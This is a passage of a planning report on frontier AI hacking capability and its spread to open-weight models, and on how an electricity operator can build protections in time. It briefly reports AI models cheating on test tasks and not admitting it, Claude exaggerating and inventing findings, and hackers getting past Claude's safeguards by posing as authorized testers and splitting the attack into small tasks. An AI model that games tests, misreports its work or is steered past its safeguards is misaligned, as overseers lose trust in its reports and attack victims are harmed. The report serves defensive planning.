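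OpenAI classifies both Astra models as "Critical," its highest level of concern about hacking ability, and AISI said its results support that classification. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion.

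GPT-6 Astra always got through a well-secured simulated network, but its results were more mixed when the security firm Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, roughly two to four times GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. It solved none in the top "Elite" category.

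NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes this progress as changing the risk calculation for all organizations. Infrastructure operators can reasonably plan on the assumption that an attacker with such a model and a foothold can take over a carefully secured but unmonitored office network in less than a day, for less than the price of a new laptop.

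### How much a few runs can prove

All these results come from small numbers of runs. The last column of the table gives each result's 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced it.

| Range and month of report (2026) | Model | Successful runs | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
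| The Last Ones, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The apparent improvement between April and May could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a difference this large would turn up by chance more than a third of the time. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy is too large to be luck.

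Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, which here means breaking the rules of the task. Every model that AISI has checked for cheating tried it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Other features of the tests lower scores. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones, and AISI expects that larger token budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the Zero Energy results. Nobody knows the net effect, so operators should not treat the scores as an upper or lower limit on what the models can do.

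### Tests on industrial systems

Zero Energy contains no operational technology (OT). AISI tests attacks on OT with another range, "Cooling Tower," which simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete the range, finishing in 3 of 10 runs.

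Some earlier evidence comes from a 48-hour industrial security contest that the company Dragos held in 2025. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) reports that an AI agent called CAI ranked in the top ten at some point, against teams from around the world. The challenges included analyzing malicious software and recorded network traffic from industrial settings. These skills are useful to an attacker, but the contest consisted of puzzles and did not test whether the agent could disrupt a plant.

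The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on physical equipment in its closed OT laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). Starting from a device at the network's edge that the attacker already controlled, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They had not seen the systems before, and they changed their approach when something blocked them.

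This is the most direct evidence that the obscurity of industrial equipment no longer protects a plant. It deserves some caution, since Booz Allen sells security services and chose the laboratory and the objectives. Moving a machine is also a much smaller achievement than causing a long outage. In a real plant, safety equipment might shut the process down first, and staff might notice a strange reading or run the pump by hand. None of the three tests measured how much service customers would lose or for how long, which an operator needs to know to set an impact tolerance.

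### Networks that fight back

Researchers have begun to add defenses to their simulations. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, put defensive software on the target machines and found that models could sometimes change their attacks to get past it. Zero Energy's defensive software did not stop the Astra models.

Defenses that react to an attack may do better. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an automated defender that closed connections and changed network rules during an attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the setup, which gives an operator little idea of what to expect. Alias Robotics sells security products and developed the defender itself. A defender that closes connections automatically could also interrupt a water plant's own control traffic, so operators would have to test it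 carefully before using it there.

None of these tests set a frontier model against a staffed security team. The nearest substitute is an exercise with human attackers, in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent a red team (a group that attacks an organization with permission) against a government services body and a water and wastewater operator at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organization spotted the first malicious file and disconnected the infected computers within 20 minutes, and in one case in 2. The other organization's staff missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones and did not respond, and the red team eventually read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the attack.

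Staff who react within 20 minutes would have hours to interrupt an attack like the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, if they recognized it. They would have almost no time in Booz Allen's laboratory, where the models crossed into the control network in 16 minutes. Quick reactions were not enough in CISA's exercise, where the red team took over the main Windows network at both organizations and reached the systems that each had named as its most sensitive. A plan that depends on staff disconnecting an intruder in time therefore needs a fallback for when they are too late.

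### How much AI helps a human attacker

Most of the tests above leave the model to work alone, but many attackers will work with it. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested would help a person. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI assistant helped people attack a network. They matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by experience in penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses), and randomly chose one person in each pair to have the assistant. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network, which had an outer zone facing the internet and internal networks behind it.

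All 40 participants got into the outer zone. Of the 20 with AI, 13 (65 percent) went on to find weaknesses in internal systems, compared with 3 of the 20 (15 percent) without it. The AI users also found more weaknesses on average, 15.3 against 5.6. They did better than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs, although a participant without AI had the best individual score.

When Yu and colleagues ran the same AI system alone, it found 22 weaknesses in the outer zone, more than the average person in either group, but none beyond it. The people who used the system stepped in 1,131 times in total, about once every eight and a half minutes each, most often to tell it what to do next. This suggests that human direction helped the attack get from exposed machines to protected ones, the part that matters most for infrastructure.

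That conclusion may already be out of date for the strongest models. The assistant ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused authorized security work, and they tested it without a human only once. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human direction on Zero Energy. The study is a better guide to how much a widely available model helps a moderately skilled attacker. About four times as many people reached the internal systems with the assistant as without it.

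AI users also made 505 attempts to attack targets that were off limits, compared with 8 by the others, although four people made most of the 505. This raises the possibility that a criminal who wants only a utility's billing data could disturb its control network by accident.

Participants who used AI tended to attack along similar paths because they all used the same system. If real attackers do likewise, a defender that runs that system against its own network may find many of their openings first. It would still miss some, since people working without AI found 16 weaknesses that no AI user did, 11 of them serious enough to give an attacker substantial access or complete control.

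## How soon adversaries get the same capability, and how to plan for it

AISI tested the strongest closed models with their safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic will not switch those safeguards off for an attacker, but attackers can get similar capabilities in other ways, some of which give defenders months of warning and some none.

### Five routes to a restricted capability

An open-weight release reaches the most people, including criminals and small groups who could never afford to train such a model. They can strip out its safeguards, but they still need hardware to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's newest open-weight model as "3T-class," or roughly three trillion parameters. That is far too big for a home computer, so a small group would have to rent servers or pay a hosting company. This obstacle is temporary. Epoch AI, a research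 group that tracks AI progress, lists a 2025 finding on its *Open-weight models* page that models small enough for consumer hardware match the general performance of frontier models within a year.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher." Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that the student gains the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, companies with a commercial interest in stopping the practice. Distilling a frontier model takes many queries and a large computing cluster, so it directly benefits rival AI companies and the states behind them. If such a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can use the model. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of improving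 its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation may not transfer hacking skill well, though. Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests, possibly because Moonshot trained it mostly on answers about other subjects.

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights gets its full capability at once. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. States are the most likely of these to get past a leading laboratory's security and to own the computers needed to run the model. Weights can also leak by accident or indiscretion. Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation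 to Advanced AI*, 2024).

An attacker can also steal the login to somebody else's account or buy it from a reseller. This takes little money or skill, so ordinary criminals can do it, and it gives immediate access to the newest models. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using stolen credentials for AI models, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. But the model still runs under the developer's control, so the developer's filters still apply and the developer can close the account. The most valuable logins therefore belong to security professionals whom developers have approved for fewer restrictions.

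Finally, a state or a large company can develop the capability itself. This is the most expensive route, and defenders get no warning if the developer keeps the model secret.

### Why capabilities spread, and what the delay is good for

Pilz and colleagues explain why a capability that one company can afford today comes within reach of many others later. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i spent on the computing to train it:

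p = f(i)

As chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, a given level of AI performance costs less each year, so more groups can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders pull ahead again (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and others reach them later.

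Two rates that Pilz and colleagues cite give a rough idea of how fast training costs fall. AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and image-recognition methods halved the computing they needed every nine months. If both rates applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, matching its performance would cost about $28 million after one year and about $2 million after three. Even $2 million is too much for most criminal gangs, so cheaper training alone would take years to give them a frontier model. A company that trains a model near the frontier and releases the weights can give them one in months.

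In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. A government can monitor the frontier by watching only a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep everybody from hacking a power grid, it would have to control more and smaller computers as costs fall. Toner concludes that trying to restrict such a capability forever would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

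Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the limited period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments and developers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier or delaying its wide release. A power company has no say over releases, but it can lengthen its own buffer by acting when a test first demonstrates a capability instead of waiting for an attack. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, or infrastructure operators too slow to change.

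Bernardi and colleagues discuss what operators should do in that time. They divide the path from an AI capability to its effects into five stages: development, spread, use, initial harm and wider impact. Restricting models affects the first two stages. Societal adaptation takes those as given and addresses the rest through avoidance (making harmful use harder or costlier), defense (making it less likely to succeed) and remedy (limiting the damage when it does). Defense roughly corresponds to prevention, and remedy to operational resilience. Their examples of remedy for attacks on critical infrastructure include redundancy and rapid repair plans. A repair plan works equally well whether the attacker downloaded the model or stole it, so operators can start on one without knowing how attackers will get the model.

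### The measured lag

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It measures the lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model roughly matches. Epoch AI uses a similar method, with an index that combines several hacking benchmarks. Barry used that index in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new, better-protected cyber ranges and published the results on December 8, 2026, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*.

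| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
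| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new AISI ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

AISI measures the lag from a closed model's release to the release of the open model that matches it, while Epoch AI counted back from October to the spring, when the closed models that GLM-5.3 roughly equals came out. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 and GPT-5.5's 162, and warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had announced the model by mid-August, so counting from the announcement gives a lag of four to five months, in line with AISI's figure. Counting from release to release is the better method for planners who want to know when today's frontier capabilities will be available to everyone.

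The lag also depends on the kind of test. Open-weight models did better on AISI's short tasks than on The Last Ones, where an attacker has to keep a long plan going. An attack on a utility is more like The Last Ones, which favors the longer figure. However, AISI considers its range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks of general capability, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Other measurements suggest a similar lag. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to Opus 4.6's. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* describes a study that used time estimates from ten security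 professionals and put an earlier model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind.

When AISI published its July estimate, nobody knew whether open-weight models would keep pace with the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The first evidence suggested they might not. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the range in one of ten runs. On 41 tasks that involved attacking known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the best models did so on 20.

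Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same model with much more training. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on a small simulated company network called Doing Life in three of ten runs, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed Zero Energy. Ten runs are too few to show which model is better, but Mythos 5 came out after the April jump, so open-weight models have now made that jump too. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held."

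### What the lag means in capability and cost

AISI's estimate that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months converts the lag into a gap in capability. Over a lag of m months, the frontier moves ahead by a factor of

2^(m/4.7)

The length of tasks that AI models can handle has been doubling about every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months and the best one can reliably handle tasks that take an expert an hour, the best closed model should handle tasks that take 1.8 to 2.8 hours. The lags of 6 to 10 months measured in 2025 would make that 2.4 to 4.4 hours. The strongest models of 2026 have beaten the trend, so the real gap is probably larger. If frontier progress accelerates, the gap in capability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same.

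A factor of two or three can matter a great deal on a particular network. The Astra models, for example, succeeded on Zero Energy, where Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed. An operator with a similarly well-protected network might be safe from every open-weight model one month but vulnerable to the best ones a few months later.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full-length range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Opus model. V4-Pro may not be the best value, since it stalled early in The Last Ones and an attacker gains little by paying for 70 runs that all stall. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs cost about $42 each. If its failed runs on Doing Life cost the same, each success cost about $140 in total, which is still too little to keep many criminals out.

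### Writing a planning assumption for an electricity operator

A hypothetical company distributes electricity from one control room through 40 substations. In mid-December 2026, it is deciding which protective measures to build and in what order.

It starts with the strongest restricted capability that a test has demonstrated and that could affect its service. Here that capability is taking over a carefully secured but unmonitored office network in a day or two, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

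Next, the company adds the lag, counting from the model's release because a test report can appear much later. Mantell and Stewart had already scored GPT-6 Astra by October 23, more than five weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results. If the company doesn't know the release date, it can count from October 23. Adding 4 months gives late February 2027, and adding 7 gives late May. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a similar but less precise forecast. According to Martin, it expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models at some point in 2027.

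The company then writes the planning assumption, naming the attacker, the date, the starting point and the loss of service to prepare for:

*From late February 2027, any criminal group with a foothold in our office network can take control of all of it within two days, for a few hundred dollars and without expert help. We may then lose remote control of all 40 substations at once and be unable to trust what our screens show. Hostile states may be able to do this already.*

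The second sentence goes further than the Zero Energy results, which did not cover OT. It relies on Booz Allen's laboratory test and on a choice to prepare for the worse case. Writing the assumption down lets engineers challenge it and test against it. A red team can try to take over the office network in two days, and a drill can show whether crews can run the substations without working screens.

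Finally, the company compares the date with the time each measure takes to build. The build times below are invented, and a real operator would get them from its engineers and suppliers.

| Measure | Build time | Ready | Compared with late February to late May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced procedure for cutting the control network off from the office | 1 month | January 2027 | In time |
| Checked offline copies of all control settings | 2 months | February 2027 | In time, barely |
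| Enough trained crews to run substations by hand in shifts | 5 months | May 2027 | In time only if the lag is long |
| Radio network that works without the internet | 9 months | September 2027 | 4 to 7 months late |
| New controllers at every substation | 24 months | December 2028 | 19 to 22 months late |

The last column shows where the company needs a stopgap. It could sign up recently retired staff until it has trained enough crews, rent satellite phones until the radio network is ready, and disconnect the oldest controllers from all outside networks until it replaces them. It should also start the slow projects now, because finishing the quick ones before ordering the radios would delay the radios further.

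Slow projects raise a further problem, because the attackers will improve while the company builds. If a measure takes B months and the lag is L months, then on the day it is finished open-weight models will match the frontier of B − L months from now. On AISI's trend, those models will handle tasks longer than today's frontier models can by a factor of

2^((B − L)/4.7)

For the new controllers, with B at 24 and L between 4 and 7, the factor is between 12 and 19. A trend extrapolated that far is unreliable, but the company would still be unwise to order controllers designed only to withstand the attacks of 2026. For a project this long, it should prefer features that work however skilled the attacker is, such as a switch that a crew can operate by hand and no computer can override.

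The company should revise the assumption whenever a developer releases a stronger open-weight model or a test shows a new capability in a frontier model. A yearly review would be too slow because the lag is 4 to 7 months.

### The design-basis threat at nuclear sites

Nuclear regulators have used planning assumptions of this kind, called design-basis threats, for decades. A design-basis threat is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear site's security must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version covers armed groups, insiders, vehicle bombs on land and water and, since 2007, cyberattacks. The commission keeps the exact number of attackers and their weapons secret, and it regularly sends mock attackers to test whether each plant's guards can stop them.

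The electricity company could copy two features. First, the regulator writes one threat description for all plants, so each plant doesn't have to employ its own intelligence analysts. Small utilities need that help even more, and a government body could publish a dated assumption for them to adapt. Second, the description limits the operator's duty. American rules do not require a nuclear plant to defend itself against an enemy state, which is the government's job. A power company cannot draw the line there, because states are among the attackers most likely to be in its network already. But it can set different goals for different attackers. For example, it could aim to keep criminals out of the control network, and to keep the power on or restore it quickly when a state gets in.

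The comparison fails on speed. The commission revised its definition of the threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and finished writing the changes into its rules in 2007, which would be more than ten times the current capability lag. An attacker with an AI model can also try fifty utilities at once, which a gang storming a plant cannot do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that nuclear weapons spread slowly because they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model weights can spread faster because they are files that anyone can copy.

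Utilities that write their own assumptions will be tempted to base them on what they can feasibly defend against, especially when an honest assumption shows that an expensive measure will be two years late. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the commission for consulting the nuclear industry in a way that gave the appearance that it had based changes on what plants considered feasible to defend against, instead of on what terrorists might do.

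### Objections to planning around a lag

The lag could shrink or disappear. It is already shorter than in 2025, and on some tests it is hard to detect. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known software flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, considered the capability already beyond the reach of controls by June. A lag can also close without a new model. Moonshot greatly improved K3 in three months by training it further to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can attempt the same. Restraint by developers may not help much. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro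 and says it cut its hacking skills*, but the model still matched Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks.

This is a good reason to plan for the short end of the range, but the method still works. If the lag fell to zero, the company's assumed date would be today. Every measure in the table would then be late, and the company would need more stopgaps for longer, but it would still want the same five measures and would still start the slow ones at once. Errors in the build times would change the plan much more, and the company can check those itself.

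A hostile state may also have the capability already, through theft, distillation or its own laboratories. It may not even need AI, since skilled human teams gained hidden access to American infrastructure before frontier models could do such work. Defenders have no buffer against these attackers, so the sample assumption treats them separately. An open-weight release still matters because it adds many more attackers and therefore many more attempts. A company that has prepared only for a rare attack by a state may have a fallback that works once but exhausts the crews and uses up the spare parts needed for the next attack.

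Conversely, simulated networks could make models look more dangerous than they are and lead operators to overbuild. AISI cautions that its latest results do not necessarily show that a model could compromise a well-defended network. An operator can limit this risk by calculating how likely an attack must be for a measure to pay for itself. Suppose that crew training costs $400,000 a year and would save customers $10 million if the attack came. The training is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 4 percent a year, and the same crews are useful after storms. New controllers that cost $3 million a year and would also save $10 million are worth buying only if the chance is above 30 percent. An operator who doubts the simulation results could reasonably pay for the crew training and wait for better evidence before replacing every controller.

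## AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure observed so far

Reports of real attacks offer a partial check on the simulations. In the second half of 2026, American, British and Canadian agencies reported that attackers had used AI against organizations, mostly in office networks and cloud services. American agencies also found attackers using it to prepare for attacks on industrial controllers. Six AI-assisted campaigns have been described publicly in enough detail to classify. They included thefts, break-ins and reconnaissance, but none reportedly caused the loss of an essential service. The attacks on American water utilities in July did interrupt service, but it is unclear whether the attackers used AI.

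### Espionage with Claude in 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, who got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm running authorized tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. They broke into a few of the targets and stole data. The aim was espionage, and Anthropic reported no interruption to services.

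Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking in.

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the hackers had tricked Claude into "assisting with and automating" their operations, but security researchers disagreed over how much was automated. Skeptics pointed out that the hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others check its account. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Even if Claude did 90 percent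 of the work, the few decisions left to people may have been the hardest part.

For a planner, the labor that AI saves matters more than its degree of autonomy. If staff time is what limits a team's attacks, the team can run five times as many when people do only 20 percent of the work, and ten times as many when they do 10 percent. In the breach models, this raises n, the number of attempts, five- to tenfold, even if the AI finds nothing a person would have missed.

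### The water attacks of July 2026

Attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27, as Vicens reported in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (2026). Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). The attacks eventually reached at least 12 states.

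These attacks targeted OT, both the controllers and the screens on which staff watch water levels. Cybersecurity Dive's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026) describes a range of effects. In two New Jersey incidents, operators temporarily could not monitor or manage exposed devices remotely, but they switched to manual operation and customers noticed nothing. In Clayton County, Georgia, the attack briefly disrupted the control systems, and officials told residents to boil their water for a few hours, until tests showed it was safe. Some utilities elsewhere lost water pressure or had flooding. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that part of the disruption came from utilities that chose to take their systems offline and operate manually.

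Investigators suspect groups linked to Iran, and a group calling itself APT Iran claimed the Minnesota attacks. Cybersecurity Dive does not mention AI in connection with the water attacks, and similar attacks in 2023, such as the one on Aliquippa, came well before any AI model could do expert-level hacking. The public accounts do not rule out that AI helped the 2026 attackers find targets or write code faster, but the attacks should not count as evidence about AI unless investigators find that the attackers used it.

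### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On August 19, about three weeks after the water attacks, five US agencies issued a joint warning. The warning, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), does concern both AI and OT. Unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploit known flaws in Siemens controllers. They found poorly protected controllers through services that catalog internet-connected devices and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Most of the targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

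The agencies reported no outage. They judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing their tools so they could cause disruption later, which would make this pre-positioning or the groundwork for it. The attackers had already gone beyond scanning and were reading and writing data on controllers.

The agencies believe AI dramatically reduced the expertise and time that such scripts require. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," Brian Proctor, who runs a company that sells security testing for OT, told Greig (2026) in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*. He added that causing the disruption takes little effort once the reconnaissance is done. That may be true of switching off a pump, but not of causing a long outage where staff can operate the system manually.

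Some of the targeted controller models run safety functions. Operators that rely on automatic shutdown to prevent an explosion or poisoning should therefore check that an attacker who reaches the ordinary controllers cannot also reach the safety equipment.

The agencies named no culprit in August. A July warning about Iran-linked attackers had also listed a Siemens controller among their targets, but this is weak evidence connecting these scripts with the water attacks, because so many industries use Siemens controllers.

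### Agent frameworks in the fall of 2026

An agentic offensive framework is software that lets an AI model plan and carry out the stages of an attack after a person gives it a goal in ordinary language. Developers made many of these tools for authorized security tests. One of them, ARTEX, came out in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Its developer withdrew it in October, but other people already had copies, and the withdrawal did little to stop its spread. A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90 percent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers, so this is not a count of attackers.

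The FBI first warned about ARTEX on November 13, in a notice that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. Attackers had used the tool since at least August in sectors including finance, energy and health care. In one campaign they took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another they compromised customers of a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organizations downstream. The FBI did not report that they had altered any backups, but a utility that plans to rebuild from copies held by an online service should also keep one offline, because attackers have already targeted such a service.

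Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to frameworks that attackers combine with cheap open-weight models or with model access from illegal resellers. It saw attackers exploit no new weaknesses and considered nearly all the attacks preventable with good security practice. The NCSC said that some incidents caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later activity, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

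The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, followed on November 30 with *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. It wrote that the frameworks don't change attackers' tactics but let them target more organizations and try a wider variety of routes into each. In the breach models, targeting more organizations raises n for the average utility, and trying more routes in each attempt raises p.

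On December 5 the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (FBI, 2026), whose title uses the US government's new official term for AI, describes campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October. In these campaigns, AI automated the stages from reconnaissance to data theft. The attackers often gained administrative control by combining several minor configuration mistakes, none of which an operator would have fixed first.

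People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, as ThreatRoundup notes, though there may be exceptions. *CISA Warns AI Agents Are Speeding Up Attacks on US Agencies* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case reported by Amazon, in which suspected Chinese spies used a framework called Cairn to find a previously unknown flaw and break into university networks without human help. The same article cites the security firm Gambit, which traced at least 105 attacks to one Chinese-speaking operator who used Cairn and other AI tools. The attacks compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. If each attack had a different target, about one in four succeeded, compared with the one in a thousand used to illustrate the breach models. However, the operator may have picked easy targets, and breaking into some part of a company's network is much easier than reaching its most important systems.

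*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. That time includes the break-in, which AISI's range tests leave out. The hypothetical electricity company's plans assume that criminals can take over its office network from late February 2027, but an operator with weaker protection should assume that they can do so now.

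Greig also cites a Reuters report that incident response firms, which help victims investigate and recover, saw 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the past month than last year. If breaches stayed that high for a year and the increase applied equally to everyone, an organization with a 10 percent yearly chance of at least one breach would instead have a 13 to 19 percent chance. Some of these firms were so overwhelmed that they turned victims away, which makes the long wait for a contractor in the shared-supplier example plausible.

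On November 30, the FBI began a three-month campaign to help businesses, utilities and local governments prepare for AI cyberattacks. One of the campaign's six aims is to "operate through disruption" (Caputo, 2026, *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*).

### How the cases divide

The table counts each campaign once, however many victims it had, and includes only campaigns whose targets belong to an infrastructure sector. American agencies count government, finance, defense and information technology among these sectors. The table therefore omits the attacks on universities. It also omits Gambit's 27 companies because their industries are not public.

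| Campaign | AI's part | Systems | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage disclosed by Anthropic, 2025 | Most of the hands-on work | Office IT | Data theft |
| South Korean financial institutions, 2026 | ARTEX automated stages of the attack | Office IT | Data theft |
| ConnectWise backup customers, 2026 | ARTEX automated stages of the attack | Cloud IT | Break-in, attempts to reach other organizations |
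| European Commission, October 2026 | ARTEX, reportedly | Office IT | Break-in |
| US aerospace companies, 2026 | Cairn automated stages of the attack | Office IT, as far as is known | Break-ins |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote and revised scripts | OT | Reconnaissance and preparation |
| Water utilities, July 2026 | Not established | OT | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices |

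Of the six campaigns that involved AI, five targeted IT and one, the Siemens campaign, targeted OT. Two of the IT campaigns led to reported data theft, and the other three were break-ins with no reported theft or outage. The Siemens campaign had not caused a reported outage either. AI's role is unknown in the only campaign in the table that disrupted an essential service.

Seven campaigns are too few to estimate how often AI-assisted attacks cause outages. Including the NCSC's downtime cases and CISA's "numerous" incidents could change the findings, but neither agency has said how many there were, and the NCSC hasn't said whether any of the downtime affected an essential service. The table suggests that attackers have so far used AI mainly where data is valuable and access is easy. Thieves have no reason to stop a pump, and although a hostile state might have one, it would probably save its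 access for a conflict.

### Why the count is unreliable

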